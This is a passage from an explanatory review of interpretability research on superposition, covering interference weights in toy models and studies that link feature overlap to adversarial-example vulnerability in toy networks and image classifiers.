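That observation is weak evidence for superposition if the effect would also be likely without it. For instance, the overlaps between token directions in language models do little to rule out other explanations, because random directions would match the toy network equally well. Researchers get stronger evidence when they change the amount of overlap and the effect changes with it, or when the toy network predicts something that other explanations don't. Two attempts to carry a toy result over to larger networks show how hard this is.

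### Weights that make no sense

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the activations of a one-layer transformer. It then calculated each feature's logit weights, which measure how strongly the feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. You would expect a feature that responds to Hebrew text to have large weights for Hebrew characters and weights near zero for other tokens.

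Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, return to three puzzling things about the actual weights:

- Features had many non-zero weights to tokens that had nothing to do with them.
- When the researchers compared two transformers trained from different random seeds, the sensible weights were positive in both, while the others showed no such agreement.
- For a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, some sensible weights were no larger than the senseless ones.

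The third point is a practical problem, because it means that researchers can't clean up the weights by deleting the small ones.

Superposition could explain why a feature that should affect only Hebrew tokens also slightly affects others. The path from a feature to a token's score runs through two sets of activations, each with fewer dimensions than there are features, so features overlap and affect whatever else shares their dimensions. Olah and colleagues call the resulting connections interference weights. These weights don't help the network and usually increase its loss slightly.

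To test this, they went back to the ReLU output model and treated U = WᵀW as a set of weights from every input feature to every output. Since the task is to return the input, only the diagonal entries are useful, and the rest are interference weights.

The researchers used 100 features, 20 dimensions and p = 0.02. With 100 features, there are 100 useful weights and 9,900 others. If the network stored every feature at length 1 and spread the directions evenly, the others would typically have a magnitude of about 0.2. To find out which weights mattered, the researchers set each one to zero and measured the change in the loss.

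This network reproduced the first two observations. Its weights formed a histogram like the one for the Hebrew feature. In two networks trained from different seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Olah and colleagues stopped training early because that gave a better match to the observations. With full training, the useful weights agreed perfectly between the two networks, and the interference weights became more regular but still did not agree.

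### Making the toy network harder to read

The third observation needed a different task, because the useful weights in the first network were all large. Olah and colleagues trained a network with separate input and output weights to compute

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a random matrix with few non-zero entries and every entry of v is −0.1. In their main example, 128 features shared 16 dimensions, and each was active with probability 0.3. The features came in eight blocks, and only features in the same block could affect one another. About 10% of the entries within a block were non-zero, with values between 0 and 1. That makes roughly 205 useful weights among 16,384, and many of them are small. In the trained network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, as they had for the base64 feature.

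The match shows that superposition is enough to produce all three observations, but not that it produced them in the transformer. Olah and colleagues say that different choices of A gave very different results and that a setting that worked was tricky to find. Even with the setting they found, the resemblance disappeared when they trained the network to convergence. This makes the match weaker evidence than if it had appeared in most settings.

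There are other possible causes. If a latent mixes several of the transformer's real features, it will have weights to tokens that don't fit its description. If the two transformers learned slightly different features, some of their weights won't match. Either could happen with or without superposition. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

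A better test would be to remove individual weights in a real model. If the senseless weights are interference, removing them should not raise the loss. This is difficult because there are so many weights: ten million features have 100 trillion pairs, and the researchers worry that they will eventually need billions of features. They propose testing a small sample exactly and using the results to judge estimates that take less computation, such as the size of a weight or its average effect. In the toy network, such estimates missed many useful weights but did much better at keeping the ones that mattered most to the loss.

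### One weight with two uses

A weight is not always a sum of contributions from different features, so interference weights can't always be separated by splitting each weight into such a sum. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that has to double two features stored as an antipodal pair, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Multiplying h by 2 doubles both features, since the sign of h indicates which one is active. A single weight of 2 therefore serves both features, whereas the weight would be 4 if each feature had contributed its own 2.

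The researchers now suspect that shared weights are sometimes closer to a maximum than to a sum, whereas parameter decomposition assumes that the pieces add up. A single piece would be a reasonable answer in this example, but it would be less natural for features that are only partly opposite and need different values from the weight they share.

Correlations between features also affect the weights. In another toy network, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features and activated two features at a time, always from the same set. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were strongly negative, as you would expect for features that never occur together.

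Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when they check whether a model is aligned, meaning it pursues the aims its developers intended, but they are not fully convinced. But these weights may be useful to someone who wants to make the model fail.

### How interference could help an attacker

Elhage and colleagues used one row of WᵀW to explain how superposition could help an attacker construct adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network err. If feature 1 has its own dimension, its row is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), and only a change to feature 1 affects its output. If it shares dimensions, the row looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). An attacker can then change many other features slightly, choosing the direction of each change so that the small effects on feature 1's output add up.

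The formula for feature dimensionality gives the size of this effect. If the ReLU and bias are ignored, a change of length δ to the input can move the output for feature i by at most δ times the length of row i. For a feature stored at length 1, the length of that row is 1/√Dᵢ, so the largest squared error is

δ²/Dᵢ

This is δ² for a feature with its own dimension, 2δ² for a member of an antipodal pair, and 5δ² for a feature in a model with five evenly spread features per dimension.

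Elhage and colleagues tested attacks 10% as long as the average input. They first followed the gradient of the loss, but this worked badly on very sparse data because most outputs were zero and had no gradient. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most harmful one. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension, as the formula predicts.

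"Toy Models of Superposition" also tests adversarial training, a standard defence in which networks are trained on attacked inputs. This reduced superposition in the toy networks, but removing it completely required attacks with 80% of the input's length. The paper offers no estimate of how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because good explanations that did not involve it already existed.

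### Gorton and Lewis: changing each side

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and suggested that superposition may be the main cause. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions, varying p from 1 down to 0.1. They added a little noise to avoid the problem with zero outputs, then attacked each network with one step along the gradient. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for one clear dip where the networks stored their features as antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis could not explain the dip. When they repeated the 2022 attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

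Changing the sparsity in this experiment changed the amount of superposition, but it also changed the inputs on which the attacks were measured. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make sparse networks look less vulnerable, since fewer outputs are active, so the true effect may be larger than the measured one.

They then reversed the experiment by training networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the example they examined closely, the average interference was about half that of the ordinary network. Many were also more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to affect robustness as well as their number.

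For a larger network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. They had no way to count the features, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and used the reconstruction error as a stand-in for superposition. With the same number of active latents, the error was lower for the more robust versions. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation for it.

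Adversarial training might simplify the activations in some other way, for instance by making the network discard fine detail in the image. The activations would then be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct even if the amount of overlap had not changed. Autoencoders can also reconstruct synthetic vectors fairly well without recovering the right features, so reconstruction error is at best an indirect measure of superposition.

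Gorton and Lewis also counted active latents on attacked images. A strong attack with many steps raised the average count in the last stage from 126 to 351, as you would expect if attacks work through many interfering features. A weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. However, unusual inputs may activate more latents for other reasons, and the comparison didn't include images altered by the same amount without trying to cause an error.

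### Stevinson and colleagues: predicting the attack

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the overlaps predict what an attack will look like. In their toy classifier, every class c has a direction w_c. To push an input from class s to class t, the most efficient attack changes the inputs for each class c in proportion to

w_c · (w_t − w_s)

If all the class directions are perpendicular and equally long, the attack changes the evidence only for the original class s and the target class t. The attacker then has to raise the evidence for t above the evidence for s, which makes t the correct answer, so the result is not an adversarial example. When the directions overlap, the attacker can change the evidence for unrelated classes and flip the prediction while s is still correct.

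The attacks found by following the gradient had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. The network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. A method that follows the gradient should therefore find it with or without superposition.

The comparisons between networks are stronger evidence. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 99% with two classes to 11% with eight. Having more classes can't explain most of this drop, because a network with ten classes and five dimensions still classified 87% of inputs correctly under attack.

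Next, they trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. Most were vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to images. For each successful attack, they compared its effect on the class scores with the effect predicted from the overlaps, leaving out the original and target classes because those would have matched automatically. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

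Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. With it, the CIFAR-10 classifier actually used 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

So the overlaps shape what an attack does to the other classes, but this doesn't establish that they make the attack possible. In two dimensions, almost any movement from one class towards another also changes the remaining scores in a fixed pattern. The narrowest CIFAR-10 classifier was also much less accurate on normal images than the widest, at 59% against 89%, but the same trend in overlap appeared in ResNet-50 classifiers whose accuracy fell less. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

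### Explanations without superposition

A calculation with a single feature shows why superposition isn't necessary for a network to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If a detector adds them up with weights of +0.018 or −0.018, its weight vector has a length of 1. An attacker who changes each number by 2/255 in the direction that raises the detector's output can move that output by 0.43, and nobody will see the difference in the image. Goodfellow and others gave an early explanation of this kind, in which tiny changes add up because a network is close to linear and has many inputs.

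Ilyas and others proposed in 2019 that networks use patterns that predict the class but are easy to disturb. They trained a network on attacked images labelled with the attacker's target class, and it learned to classify normal images correctly. This makes sense if the attacks contained real but fragile evidence for that class. Gorton and Lewis offer another reading that also fits the result, in which attacks combine pieces of useful features that happen to interfere.

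Other researchers attribute adversarial vulnerability to narrow or low-rank layers in general. Stevinson and colleagues respond by comparing two sets of three directions in a plane. Both sets include w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), but the third direction is (1, 1)/√2 in the first set and (1, −1)/√2 in the second. An attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the third class's inputs unchanged in the first set but reduces them strongly in the second. Both sets have the same rank, so rank alone can't predict the attack, though it could still explain much of the vulnerability. These explanations can also all be true, since an attacker only needs the easiest route to an error.

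### An entropy measure and a contrary result

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues set out to test this with a measure that doesn't require a list of features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation. The number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

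H is the entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is only about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, and a value above 1 means there are more effective features than neurons.

The researchers tested the measure on 100 toy networks of the 2022 design, with twenty features in five dimensions and varying sparsity. The autoencoder estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values taken from the networks' weights, so the measure ranks toy networks well. The researchers advise using it mainly for comparisons, because the absolute number changes with the autoencoder's settings.

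They then applied it to image classifiers of several designs and widths, with and without adversarial training. The effect went both ways:

- On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised the number of effective features, in some cases to twice the original number.
- On tasks with ten classes, the number often fell, by up to 60%.
- The narrowest networks lost features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes.
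- In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while late layers gained up to four times as many. At a quarter of the normal width, the gain in the late layers disappeared.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that, under adversarial training, a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to drop some. Several results don't fully fit this explanation. In some networks, for instance, mild adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it.

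This contradicts the prediction, supported by both toy studies, that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a network to lose features on a task that hard. The toy networks also had far more features than dimensions, so they lacked spare capacity.

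The studies also measured different things. Entropy depends on how evenly the latents share the activation, not on the angles between their directions. If adversarial training made rare latents fire more strongly, F would rise without any change in overlap. Reconstruction error can also fall for unrelated reasons. A network could even become more robust while storing more features, if it moved the harmful overlaps where an attacker could not use them. The toy networks that were more robust than their feature count predicted may have done something like this.

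To settle the question, researchers would have to change the overlap between features in a large network while keeping its data, size and accuracy the same, and then attack it. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to do this in a real model. Stevinson and colleagues come closest by using narrow layers, but these limit what the classifier can do as well as how it arranges its classes.
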